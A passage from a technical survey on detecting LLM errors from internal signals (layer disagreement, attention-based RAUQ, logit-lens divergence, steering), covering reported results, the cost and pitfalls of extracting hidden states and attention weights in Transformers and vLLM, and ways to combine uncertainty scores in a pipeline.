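| Liu and colleagues | Confidence in each layer's own top token | All steps, last few layers | High |
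| Sun and colleagues | Average JSD from the final layer | Each reasoning step, late layers | Neither very low nor very high |

### How *Listen to the Layers* uses disagreement

Subbalakshmi and colleagues built a decoding method, CoCoA, that acts wherever a second token has at least 30% of the top token's probability. The model continues from each candidate token to produce a short span. CoCoA averages the span's hidden states at each layer and computes $D$, the average cosine distance either between neighbouring middle layers or between each middle layer and the final one. The main version then picks the span with the highest value of

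$$\log p\,(1+\alpha D),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the span and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, a span with a log probability of −2.0 and a disagreement of 0.5 scores −3.0. It loses to a less probable span with a log probability of −2.2 and a disagreement of 0.2, which scores −2.64.

The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. The "both" column is the product of the two before it.

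| Decoding | Truthful | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 66.0 | 57.3 | 37.8 | 13.5 |
| CoCoA without disagreement ($\alpha = 0$) | 76.3 | 55.4 | 42.2 | 23.3 |
| CoCoA with disagreement ($\alpha = 1$) | 80.0 | 62.8 | 50.2 | 22.1 |

About 10 of the 14 points gained in truthfulness come from choosing between spans by probability alone. Refusals, which count as truthful, also rose by about 10 points. Disagreement itself adds just under 4 points of truthfulness and 7 of informativeness. That is a worthwhile gain for this model, but the combined figure fell for the larger Qwen2.5 models, from 42.7 to 40.2 (14B) and from 52.2 to 51.9 (32B). On GSM8K, accuracy with Llama rose from 70.6% to 71.8%, which is 16 more correct answers out of 1,319, but there is no $\alpha = 0$ result to compare it with.

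Subbalakshmi and colleagues also compared correct and hallucinated answers to the same 817 questions, which removes differences in question difficulty. The effect size was above 0.36 on these questions and above 0.85 on 100 dialogue summaries. But they tested the combined CoCoA score, which includes the log probability, so the test does not show that disagreement alone separates correct from hallucinated output.

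### What could explain the difference

The type of task is the obvious suspect, since *Listen to the Layers* is mostly about facts and the deep-thinking ratio is about mathematics and science. It cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also used reasoning tasks, and measured confidence by

$$g(z) = \frac{(w_{\hat c}\cdot z)^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2},$$

where $z$ is a layer's normalised hidden state and $w_{\hat c}$ is the output-matrix row of the token that this layer ranks first. They report AUROCs for three models, four datasets and the last three layers. All 36 are above 0.5, though they range from 0.503 to 0.779, so the direction is more consistent than the strength.

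These results may not contradict those of Chen and colleagues, because a layer's confidence is distinct from its agreement with the final prediction. In the earlier example about the capital of France, layer 16 has high confidence but is far from the final prediction, while layer 24 has low confidence but counts as settled. An answer can therefore have many late-settling tokens and high confidence at every layer.

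The choice of measure doesn't so easily explain the conflict with *Listen to the Layers*. When Chen and colleagues replaced JSD with the cosine distance between hidden states, late settling was still associated with correct answers, though more weakly. However, they looked for tokens that settle in the last 15% of layers, whereas CoCoA uses the middle third. CoCoA's results depend on which layers it uses. When it measured disagreement over all layers, the combined TruthfulQA score was 42.8, barely above the 42.2 without a disagreement term.

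Token type, rather than "effort", could explain why the ratio correlates positively with correctness in reasoning traces. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, Chen and colleagues show that words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while results after "+" or "=" settle late. The answer "13" settled earlier once it had appeared in the text. A trace that reaches its answer by calculation would then have a higher ratio than one full of verbal hesitation or repetition, and would probably be correct more often. Comparing only numbers with numbers would test this. Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring only at the "True" or "False" token.

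Whether a higher value goes with better accuracy can also depend on which answers are compared. Xie and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning makes models more accurate but reduces agreement between layers. Among answers with written reasoning, however, the correct ones have more agreement. Similarly, raising the reasoning level of GPT-OSS-120B improved accuracy and lowered the deep-thinking ratio, but within each level a higher ratio went with better accuracy. Pooling the levels could therefore make a higher ratio appear to go with worse accuracy, an instance of Simpson's paradox.

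Finally, errors may come with either low or high divergence. Sun and colleagues gave a small reasoning model arithmetic problems that contained an irrelevant remark. Steps that the remark misled had lower divergence, which they read as shallow pattern matching. In wrong traces, steps with a sudden peak in divergence often followed a correct step and introduced an error, which they call overthinking. They took these peaks only from wrong traces, so it is unclear how often equally high peaks occur in correct ones. Their cut-off for a peak is also hard to reuse. It is 0.00004 (reported as 4 after multiplying by 100,000), which is so small for JSD, which can reach 1 bit, that the code probably computes something other than the printed formula.

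Before deciding whether a high value means an answer is more or less likely to be correct, a user should choose the model, reasoning level, token positions, layers and distance measure, then plot the error rate against the score on labelled answers. The plot is needed because the AUROC can be near 0.5 when errors are concentrated at both high and low scores. The user should also check that the direction holds among answers of similar length and on similar subjects. Small samples can mislead, since with 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, a score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time.

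### Does low attention mean lost grounding?

Vazhentsev and colleagues propose a causal explanation for RAUQ. They argue that attention to the preceding token reflects how naturally the current token follows from it. On their account, a hallucinating model relies more on general expectations about what usually comes next and attends less to the immediate context. Their evidence is that attention in selected heads correlates with answer quality.

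The drop could have contributed to the error only if the weight comes from the step that predicts "falcon", and the paper does not make clear whether it does. If the weight is instead the one that "falcon" gives to the token before it, the model computes it after choosing "falcon", so the drop could affect only later words.

In a related experiment, Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the attention weights with layer integrated gradients, which estimate how much part of a network contributes to an output by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline. They applied this method to the linear layer after the attention heads and split the layer into one segment per head. The table gives mean PRR for Llama-3.1 8B on the seven datasets they used.

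| Version | Mean PRR |
|---|---|
| RAUQ with attention weights | 0.444 |
| RAUQ with integrated gradients | 0.440 |
| Perplexity | 0.377 |
| RAUQ's recurrence without attention | 0.329 |

The reported 0.4% drop is 0.004 in PRR, or about 0.9% of the original value. Using gradients instead of attention weights therefore keeps nearly all the benefit, so RAUQ does not depend on the weights themselves. The lost-grounding explanation could still be right, because the gradients also come from the attention module and may measure the same reliance on the preceding token.

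Both versions keep RAUQ's dependence on length, and most of the benefit may instead come from that. If so, almost any number below one could replace the attention weight, and neither version would reveal much about individual tokens. The constant-weight test suggested in the section on attention would settle this.

### What an intervention would have to show

A signal can correlate with errors without causing them. For example, rare names might produce unusual attention patterns and predictions that settle only in late layers. Models also get rare names wrong more often, so the signal would track rarity. Errors might also change the signal, since a wrong word can make the rest of the sentence odd and alter the attention weights that follow.

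An experimenter could test whether low attention causes errors by restoring the head's usual weight at the step that predicts a doubtful word. If low attention is the cause, the correct word should become more probable. Lowering the weight before correct words should also produce errors, and similar changes to other heads should have less effect. Since a head's weights sum to one, raising one means lowering others, so the result should not depend on which ones the experimenter lowers.

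*Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate* (2024) describes a much coarser intervention, disabling whole attention layers. Disabling layer 12 or 16 sharply reduced accuracy in LLaMA 2-7B-Chat, while disabling layer 3 or 23 raised it in Gemma-7B-instruct. These layers evidently affect the answers, but each does too many things for the results to be evidence about attention to the preceding token.

Liu and colleagues come closer, because they intervene on a confidence signal directly. At each generated token, their method USteer moves the hidden state a fixed distance in the direction that most increases $g$:

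$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x g}{\lVert\nabla_x g\rVert}.$$

They apply it in the last three intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B and the last eight of Qwen2.5-3B, and tune $\alpha$ for each dataset on validation data. The table shows percentage accuracy when the model always chooses the most probable token.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50.9 | 58.5 | 34.2 | 37.8 |
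| Llama with USteer | 54.1 | 63.3 | 36.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen | 77.7 | 68.6 | 79.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen with USteer | 79.2 | 70.7 | 81.0 | 55.1 |

All eight figures rose, but the 95% intervals are about ±6 points for StrategyQA and AQuA and ±2 to 3 points for the others. Liu and colleagues accept that these results are not conclusive. Their better evidence comes from sampled answers to CommonsenseQA with Llama, where accuracy rose by 2.0 to 3.3 points at four temperatures. These gains are larger than the variation between five runs, although every run used the same questions.

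The gain was largest, at 14.4 points, for the 5% of answers in which the model was least confident. Much of that gain may not depend on this particular signal, since DoLa gained 8.5 points on the same answers and two methods with trained steering directions gained 9.8 each. These answers are presumably often wrong, so almost any change could correct more of them than it spoils.

Liu and colleagues do not report the natural control, a shift of the same size in a random direction. This control matters because steering seemed to help wherever they applied it. On StrategyQA with Qwen, steering the lower, middle or upper layers raised accuracy by 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9 points respectively. Each gain amounts to one or two questions out of 229, at the best of nine steering strengths.

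Even with that control, a gain would show only that pushing the hidden state towards confidence helps, not that low confidence caused the original errors. Liu and colleagues warn that the push can also reinforce a confident mistake. In their sampling tests at temperature 1, the push raised the average probability of the chosen tokens from 0.675 to 0.719, so a pipeline that steers its model would need to recalibrate any score based on those probabilities.

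### What to tell a user about a flagged word

If a system highlights the word "falcon", its operator can truthfully say that it received a high uncertainty score. Saying that the model was guessing or had lost track of the text would claim a cause that nobody has established.

The operator can also say how often flagged words are wrong, but only after checking a sample of them. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured RAUQ's accuracy only on whole answers, and those results can't replace this check. The share of flagged words that are wrong can be surprisingly low because most words are correct. Suppose 2% of words are wrong, and the system flags 80% of those and 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 words, it would flag 16 wrong ones and 49 correct ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged words would be wrong.

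Readers also need a caution about unflagged words, because RAUQ often misses misconceptions that the model has learned well. Vazhentsev and colleagues recommend using it alongside external verification and human oversight. With the invented figures above, an honest notice would read: "Our automatic check gave this word a high uncertainty score. In tests on similar answers, about one in four flagged words was wrong. Words without a flag can also be wrong, so please check important facts against a source."

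## Extracting the signals and what it costs

Serving software normally discards a model's hidden states and attention weights within milliseconds. Keeping them requires access to the running model and careful memory management, since the full attention weights for one long text can take up more memory than the model itself. The extraction code also needs testing, because most mistakes produce plausible numbers instead of an error message.

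### What each kind of access provides

| Data | Scores that use it | Closed interface | Hosted open model | Own server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of each chosen token | Sequence probability, perplexity | Sometimes | Often | Yes |
| Whole final distribution | Mean token entropy, RAUQ for instruction-tuned models | At most the top few tokens | Usually the top few tokens | Yes |
| Hidden states | Deep-thinking ratio, EAGLE, Internal Confidence, Chain-of-Embedding | No | Rarely | Yes |
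| Attention weights | RAUQ, Attention Score | No | Rarely | Yes, with extra work |

Bouchard and Chauhan point out that many commercial interfaces don't return token probabilities. If an interface returns probabilities for only the top few tokens, users have to approximate entropy, and P(True) works only when both option letters are among those tokens.

Companies that host open models mostly offer the same kind of interface, so open weights alone don't guarantee access to a hosted model's internals. One exception is NDIF, a service that gives users of the Python library NNsight access to the internals of remotely hosted models. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) mentions it in a survey of extraction tools.

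The label "white-box" does not reliably indicate what a method needs. Bouchard and Chauhan use it for methods that need only token probabilities. LM-Polygraph's *Uncertainty Estimation Toolkit for Transformer Language Models* applies it to both perplexity and RAUQ, although only perplexity can run on a commercial interface that returns log-probabilities.

### What the main software returns

Hugging Face Transformers, the standard Python library for open models, returns hidden states when the user sets `output_hidden_states=True`. For Llama-3.1 8B, the result has 33 entries, one for the input embeddings and one for each of the 32 layers. The embeddings are entry 0, so entry 20 is the state after the 20th layer, and a program that counts layers from zero will be off by one. In the library's Llama code, only the last entry has passed through the final normalisation.

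vLLM, an engine for serving many requests at once, has been able to save hidden states since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the feature builds on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the large one to check. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a route for them. The new feature sends them to a dummy draft model that only stores them.

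According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the user chooses which layers' states to save, and the engine writes one file per request. By default the file covers only the prompt, but the option `include_output_tokens` adds the answer. The last layer's states are saved without the final normalisation, which Transformers applies. The user must turn off chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt over several steps, because the feature does not work with it.

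In LM-Polygraph's *Basic usage*, the user loads a Transformers model and passes it to the toolkit, so the user also controls which attention code the model runs. The toolkit can also generate with vLLM, but it has a separate set of scoring methods for that. Anyone planning to use RAUQ with vLLM should first check that the set includes it.

Some tools depend on vLLM internals, which can change with any release. Khatri's library, Undercurrent, checks the vLLM version when it runs and accepts only 0.28. A production system should pin its versions in the same way.

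### Why fast attention code has no weights to return

For a text of 4,096 tokens, each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1 8B has a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights. At two bytes an entry, that comes to

$$4{,}096^2 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 \approx 34 \text{ billion bytes},$$

or 34 GB, about twice the size of the model. RAUQ uses only the weight on the preceding token. Keeping that one entry per token and head takes 4,096 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, about 8 MB.

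Basic attention code, which Transformers calls "eager", does build these matrices, one layer at a time. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* describes this as a bottleneck that the faster implementations avoid. FlashAttention, for example, is a fused kernel, a single GPU program that does several steps without writing the intermediate results to main memory. It divides the computation into small blocks that fit in the GPU's fast on-chip memory.

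A small example shows why the kernel never produces the final weights. Suppose a token has scores of 2, 1 and 3 for three earlier tokens, and the kernel processes the first two in one block. Softmax needs the sum of the exponentials. To avoid very large numbers, the kernel subtracts the highest score so far, which gives $e^0 + e^{-1} = 1.37$. The first token's share is then 1/1.37, or 0.73. The next block contains the score of 3, so the kernel rescales the old sum by $e^{-1}$ and adds 1, which gives 1.50. The first token's true weight is $e^{-1}/1.50 = 0.24$, but the kernel has already discarded that token's score. It computes the exact output from the running sum and the running average of the value vectors, which it rescales in the same way.

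ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* concludes that neither vLLM's extraction feature nor its own tool can capture attention weights without a change to the kernel. In the Transformers library, requesting attention weights from fast attention code can return a list of empty values without raising an error.

### Three workarounds

The simplest solution is to load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`, or to switch an already loaded model to eager code only for scoring. One layer's matrices take up 1.07 GB for 4,096 tokens. A short function that copies the needed entries after each layer and discards the rest avoids storing all the layers' matrices, which would take 34 GB. The library's own option for returning attention keeps them all, so it suits only short texts.

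The second option is to let the fast kernel run and recompute only the needed weights from the queries and keys. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, do this with a plug-in for vLLM, which saves both sets of vectors and recomputes attention for the heads listed in a configuration file. A single weight still requires the query's dot product with every earlier key, because softmax divides by the sum over all of them. (Some kernels can return the logarithm of that sum, and then one dot product is enough.)

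Without that shortcut, RAUQ must compute a dot product with every earlier key for each of the 416 heads in Llama-3.1 8B's 13 middle layers. A token in a 4,096-token text has about 2,048 earlier keys on average, and each dot product takes 256 operations. The total is about 220 million operations per token, or 1.4% of the forward pass. Fixing one head per layer in advance, which barely reduced RAUQ's accuracy, lowers the total to about 7 million.

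The Transformers library also lets users register their own attention function, which could call the fast kernel and compute the extra weights separately. Hugging Face warns that such a function needs a matching mask function registered under the same name. Otherwise the library passes no mask, and the model may attend to padding or later tokens without raising an error.

The third option, replay, extracts the signals after generation. The serving engine generates the answer at full speed and saves the token IDs. A second program then runs the prompt and answer through the model in one pass. Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, this pass produces the same state at each position as generation did, apart from rounding. Replay still needs eager code or recomputation to get attention weights.

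A replay repeats all the arithmetic but takes far less time than generation, because the GPU reads the model's weights from memory once instead of once per token. At 7 ms per token, a typical speed for this model on an Nvidia H100, a 500-token answer takes 3.5 seconds to generate. Its replay takes 8 trillion operations, or about 0.02 seconds at 400 trillion operations per second. A long prompt adds to the replay time unless the engine has cached it.

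Klassert's (2026) master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, used this design, with vLLM for generation and Transformers for replay. This let Klassert return to the same answers several times to extract different token positions. Memory was the main constraint. Klassert capped answers at 4,000 tokens, and on programming-contest problems some models often reached this limit before producing a program.

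### The cost of reading every layer

Applying the output matrix to one hidden state takes 4,096 × 128,256 multiplications and as many additions, about 1.05 billion operations. Doing this for all 31 intermediate layers adds 33 billion operations per token. The forward pass takes about 16 billion, two for each of the model's 8 billion parameters, so the total roughly triples.

The delay can grow much less than the arithmetic. When a GPU generates a single answer, it spends most of each step reading 16 GB of model weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so this takes about 5 ms, while 33 billion operations take less than 0.1 ms at the chip's rated speed. The added delay stays small only if the code collects the hidden states from all the layers and applies the output matrix to them together. Code that applies the 1.05 GB matrix separately at every layer reads another 33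 GB per token, which adds about 10 ms and triples the delay. In a replay or a large batch, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so the delay grows as much as the arithmetic whichever way the matrix is applied.

Storing the logits from 31 layers for 4,096 tokens takes 33 GB at two bytes per entry. If the code instead computes each divergence immediately and keeps only that number, it needs to store about 0.5 MB.

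Skipping a layer saves 1.05 billion operations per token, and some scores need only a few layers. In a 32-layer model, the deep-thinking ratio counts a token as late if its divergence stays above 0.5 in all of layers 1 to 27. The code can check layer 27 first, because if the divergence there is 0.5 or less, the token is not late. If one token in five needs the full check, the code checks an average of about six layers per token instead of 27, and the ratio is unchanged. The stricter rule of Yauw and colleagues needs only layers 27 to 31.

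EAGLE and Internal Confidence avoid the problem because EAGLE uses only ten rows of the output matrix and Internal Confidence only two. Their main overhead is the extra pass over the prompt. Chain-of-Embedding does not use the output matrix at all, and it can add up hidden states as they arrive instead of storing them, which would take about 1.1 GB for all 32 layers and 4,096 tokens.

### Measured runtimes

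Vazhentsev and colleagues timed several methods with Llama-3.1 8B on one H100 with 80 GB of memory, processing one question at a time.

| Method | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 1.16 |
| RAUQ | 1.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 6.40 |
| SAR, another sampling method | 10.71 |

The figures are averages over the test questions from all twelve datasets. They support the claim that RAUQ's formula adds almost no running time, but the main text does not specify which attention code the 1.16-second baseline used. If the baseline also ran eager code, the comparison leaves out the slowdown from giving up a fused kernel, which would be small for short questions but could be large for long documents. The gap between RAUQ and semantic entropy also depends on the set-up, since a server with spare capacity can generate semantic entropy's samples in parallel. This shortens the delay but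 does not reduce the total computation.

Extracting the signals can add much more overhead than computing the score. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured the overhead of copying every layer's hidden states and the final logits from an H100 to the computer's main memory. They ran 500 requests from each of two chat datasets through three models, including Llama-3.1 8B. The overhead averaged 29% for a hand-written generation loop in Transformers and 39% for NNsight. The standard Transformers option ran out of memory with 64 requests in a batch. Their library, DMI-Lib, averaged 1.9% because it copies the data in the background. When seven tensors were copied from each layer, ordinary PyTorch hooks (functions that run whenever a chosen part of the model finishes) added 47% overhead and DMI-Lib added 3.6%.

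These figures are for moving all the data off the GPU. A method that computes a confidence score can avoid most of that transfer by first reducing the data to a few numbers per token on the GPU.

Yu and colleagues also found an early version of vLLM Hook unusable for live serving. At one request per second, the median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 ms, compared with 12 to 34 ms without vLLM Hook. Each hook stopped generation to copy data and prevented vLLM from using CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that run with little delay. In November 2026, Ko and colleagues released a version that builds the data capture into these graphs. They report only a small slowdown in generation, so the older figures are not a fair measure of this version.

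### What breaks when the model or engine changes

Code written for one engine can read the wrong tensor in another. In vLLM's Llama code, a layer returns two tensors, and the hidden state is their sum. A hook that reads only the first tensor gets the feed-forward network's output instead, which is the same size as the hidden state. *VERS* (2026), which edits hidden states during generation, also had to work on the sum.

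Batching creates a second problem, because vLLM joins the tokens of all current requests into one long tensor and their order changes at every step. Khatri's library reads the scheduler's records to work out which row belongs to which request. Without this step, one user's answer could get a confidence score computed from another user's answer.

Attention varies even more between models, and Vazhentsev and colleagues had to convert each model's weights to a common format. In grouped attention, several query heads share a key head. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key heads, so query heads 0 to 3 all use key head 0. It still has 32 sets of attention weights per layer, but code that recomputes them must pair each query head with the right key head. The code must also use the queries and keys after token positions have been encoded in them. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents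 -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) captured them after this step, at the input of the attention operation. The model ran on two GPUs, each with half of the heads, so the study also had to join the halves afterwards.

In sliding-window layers, a token attends only to recent tokens. The preceding token is always in the window, so RAUQ can still use the attention weight on it, but that weight will tend to be higher because attention is spread over fewer tokens. GPT-OSS mixes these layers with full-attention layers. It also adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, so its attention weights sum to less than one, and recomputing them with an ordinary softmax makes them too large.

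Linear attention replaces the separate keys with a running summary of earlier tokens, so there are no softmax weights to extract. Some recent models use it in most layers, so the middle third of layers, which RAUQ uses, may include only a few with weights to extract. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest their gradient-based variant for such models, but it requires backward passes. Hidden-state methods still work on these models.

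Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many feed-forward networks. Their hidden states are usable if the hook reads them after the layer has combined the experts' outputs. However, the logit lens takes relatively more compute in these models. GPT-OSS-20B uses about 3.6 billion parameters per token, which takes about 7 billion operations, while applying the logit lens to its 23 intermediate layers takes 27 billion.

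Some models also change the logits after applying the output matrix. Gemma 2 limits their size with a tanh function, so a logit lens has to apply the same function.

Quantisation stores the model's weights in fewer bits, which slightly changes every hidden state. A replay should therefore use the same quantised model that generated the answer, and a threshold set on the 16-bit version needs rechecking. If the engine also compresses its stored keys, attention recomputed from uncompressed keys will differ slightly from the attention used during generation.

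Chat templates add tokens that users never see, such as a marker that opens the model's turn. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last of these tokens, so a score that starts at the user's question mark uses the wrong position. A replay of a saved answer must use the same template without adding a second start-of-text token. It should also reuse the saved token IDs, because converting the answer to text and back can produce different tokens.

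Even a correct replay may not reproduce the original numbers. Klassert found small but significant differences in token probabilities between vLLM and Transformers, and Schmitt-Ulms cites such mismatches as a reason to extract hidden states inside vLLM. Different GPU programs add numbers in different orders and round at different points, and in a mixture-of-experts model a tiny change can send a token to a different expert. Replaying the answer through vLLM, as a prompt with one new token to generate, removes most of these differences.

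Capturing data can also change the model's output. Yu and colleagues compared Qwen3-0.6B with and without hooks in vLLM. Capturing hidden states left the output bit-for-bit identical, but capturing queries or keys changed it slightly at 16-bit precision, because those hooks force the GPU to write out, and therefore round, numbers it would otherwise have kept at higher precision.

### Checks that catch extraction errors

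Researchers run into these faults too, and the pre-registered audit discussed in "Turning a score into a probability, a threshold or a guarantee" reports a capture bug. A builder can run the following checks in an afternoon and repeat them after every software update:

1. Apply the output layer to the last captured hidden state and compare the result with the log-probabilities from generation. A large gap points to missing or repeated normalisation, the wrong tensor or a shift by one position.
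2. Compute the full attention matrices for a short text with eager code. Each row should sum to one (less for GPT-OSS), with nothing above the diagonal. Then compare the recomputed weights with the corresponding entries.
3. Print each token of a short chat answer next to its score. This shows whether template tokens have slipped in and whether the number of scores matches the number of tokens. A generation loop usually stops without processing its last token, so it gives one row of attention fewer than a replay.
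4. Score the same saved answer alone and in a batch with texts of other lengths. The scores should agree apart from rounding, unless the code mixes up requests or reads padding.
5. Run a tiny model with random weights in both engines at 32-bit precision. Khatri's test requires the hidden states at the first and last layers to match within a relative error of 0.001. Reading the feed-forward output by mistake gives an error of around 1.
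6. Generate some answers with capture on and off, always choosing the most probable token. If the texts differ, the hooks are changing the model's behaviour.
7. For a few hundred answers, extract the score both during generation and in a replay. Small differences in the values are harmless if the ranking hardly changes, but answers close to a threshold can still end up on the other side of it. A system that replays in production should therefore set its threshold on replayed scores.

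## Adding the signal to an existing uncertainty pipeline

Once the extraction code works, a builder has to decide where to use the internal signal in the pipeline. The signal can replace the current score, be combined with another score, or change the token values inside an existing formula. The builder can also use it to decide which questions need more samples or to choose among several samples.

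| Connection | Inputs | Suitable use | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the score | One new score per answer | The current score is weak or slow | The old threshold stays in place |
| Change token values | One number per token | The formula works, but some tokens distort it | A wrong token gets a low weight |
| Combine scores | Two or more scores per answer | The scores make different errors | The score with the widest spread dominates |
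| Gate further sampling | A cheap score for every answer, a costly one for some | Sampling helps but is too slow to use every time | Confident errors pass the gate |
| Choose among samples | Several answers per question | Answers that a program can compare, such as numbers | All the samples share an error |

### Replacing the current score

Replacing the existing score with the new one changes the fewest parts of the pipeline. The builder computes both scores for a set of recent answers, reverses the sign of the new score if it falls as the old one rises, and sets a new threshold. Logging the old score for a while lets the builder compare the two on live traffic.

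A builder can set a workable first threshold without labels. If the old score sends 12% of answers to a reviewer, the new threshold can be the value that 12% of recent answers exceed on the new score. The reviewers' workload then stays the same, though the share of errors they catch may change.

Replacing semantic entropy with RAUQ removes the need for extra samples, and RAUQ had the higher mean AUROC in the tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues (0.716 against 0.640). Its small lead over perplexity, though, may not justify the work of extracting attention weights. Two scores with the same AUROC can flag different answers, so it is worth reading some of the errors that only the old score catches before removing it.

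### Changing token values inside a formula

Many formulas for scoring a response take one number per token, so a builder can keep the formula and change the numbers. RAUQ does this with perplexity, replacing each token's probability with a confidence value that also depends on attention. The new values have to suit the formula, since a logarithm requires positive numbers and a product of token values is a probability only if each value is a probability.

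Reweighting keeps the probabilities but changes how much each one counts, as in the weighted geometric mean in the section on attention. The weights could also come from layer-logit divergence. In the answer "It's Paris", the three tokens had probabilities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95, and most of the doubt was about whether to begin with "It". Suppose their average layer-logit divergences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.125, 0.125 and 0.75, and the confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.89 because the choice of opening word now matters less. (This weighting is an illustration, not a published method.)

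Weighting can also hide an error. If the model writes "Lyon" with a low probability and the divergence at that token is also low, the small weight removes most of the warning that the low probability would give. Shifting the weights by one position causes a similar problem, because each weight then applies to the neighbouring token.

### From token scores to a response, a sentence or a claim

Whatever the token values are, the pipeline has to reduce them to one number. The best rule depends on how errors are spread. Vazhentsev and colleagues distinguish errors that run through a whole text, as in a poor summary, from errors in a single factual token, as in a short answer. An average suits the former and a minimum the latter. (The minimum of a confidence score corresponds to the maximum of an uncertainty score.)

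The table shows what happens to one doubtful token with a probability of 0.10 when every other token has 0.99.

| Tokens in the answer | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

At fifty tokens, the wrong token has so little effect on the geometric mean that this answer would rank as safer than a correct one whose wording could easily have varied, giving every token a probability of 0.94. With the arithmetic mean, the same problem appears in shorter answers, and the wrong token has no effect on the median. This fits the results for RAUQ on Llama-3.1 8B, where replacing the average of logarithms with an arithmetic mean lowered the mean PRR from 0.413 to 0.393, and replacing it with a median lowered the mean PRR to 0.346.

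The minimum has the opposite problem, because a long answer has more chances to include a harmless but improbable word. If 1% of tokens are rare synonyms with a probability below 0.10, a threshold of 0.10 on the minimum would flag about 10% of ten-token answers and 87% of 200-token answers because of these synonyms alone.

Scoring each sentence separately is a compromise. *HD-NDEs* (2025) lists the usual formulas, which take the average or maximum of the negative log probability or the entropy within a sentence. If the doubtful date is in a ten-token sentence, that sentence has a geometric mean of 0.79 however long the rest of the answer is. Using the lowest sentence score as the response score keeps the other sentences from diluting it. However, the lowest score still tends to fall as the number of sentences grows, and this length effect also distorts scores based on sliding windows (see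 "Checking that the signal adds information").

Claims are harder to score from tokens. The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" makes at least three claims, which share the tokens of the name. A program that extracts claims usually rewrites them as separate sentences, so the builder has to match each claim to the original tokens before averaging their scores. The builder can instead put each claim in a new prompt and compute P(True), which takes one short pass per claim.

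Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *LoRU* that the words before an answer can change the model's confidence in it, even when the answer stays the same. A fixed cut-off may therefore mean different things in different parts of a long reasoning trace, so LoRU ranks each token's uncertainty against that of the previous 20 tokens. A token more uncertain than 18 of them gets a rank of 0.9. LoRU uses these ranks to select tokens, then averages the selected tokens' original uncertainties to get the score.

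One version of LoRU uses only the five-token span with the highest average rank, another takes the top token from each block of 20, and a third keeps every token but weights the sentences. Zhang and colleagues report a higher AUROC in 76.9% of 65 settings, but that figure appears to use the best version for each setting, which a user could not know in advance. The versions performed very differently with Qwen3.5-4B on three years of AIME problems. The top token per block had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.63 and 0.91, about the same as the plain average of negative log probabilities (0.81, 0.62 and 0.91). The single top span had AUROCs of 0.46, 0.31 and 0.36, so it tended to rate correct answers as riskier than wrong ones. LoRU also has no ranks for the first 20 tokens, so it can't be used for short answers.

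### Combining two response scores

Adding two raw scores rarely works because their scales differ. The example below has five invented answers, each with a mean layer-logit divergence in bits and the negative log of its sequence probability. Assume that higher values of both scores went with more errors on a set of labelled answers.

| Answer | Divergence | Negative log probability | Sum | Ranks | Mean rank |
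|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 4.0 | 4.20 | 1 and 3 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.45 | 5 and 1 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.25 | 9.0 | 9.25 | 2 and 5 | 3.5 |
| D | 0.40 | 6.0 | 6.40 | 4 and 4 | 4.0 |
| E | 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.30 | 3 and 2 | 2.5 |

The sum ranks the answers C, D, A, E, B, from most to least uncertain. The negative log probability alone gives the same order. Adding the divergence doesn't change the order because its values differ by at most 0.25, while the negative log probabilities differ by up to 8.

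Ranking the answers from 1 (most certain) to 5 gives both scores the same spread. By mean rank, D is the most uncertain answer because it is fairly uncertain on both scores, and B moves from last place to third. However, ranks lose information about distance, so the step from 6.0 to 9.0 counts as much as the step from 1.0 to 2.0.

A new answer has no rank on its own, so a live system has to compare it with a stored set of recent answers. If its divergence is higher than that of 80% of the stored answers and its negative log probability is higher than that of 40% of them, the combined score is 0.60. The stored answers don't need labels, but they have to resemble current traffic. If users start asking harder questions, the same answer gets a different percentile once the set is updated.

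Using equal weights means assuming that the scores are about equally informative and make different errors. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose that right and wrong answers have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and that the score already in use has an AUROC of 0.70.

| Second score | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|
| AUROC of 0.70, unrelated errors | 0.77 |
| AUROC of 0.70, correlation of 0.9 with the first | 0.70 |
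| Uninformative | 0.64 |

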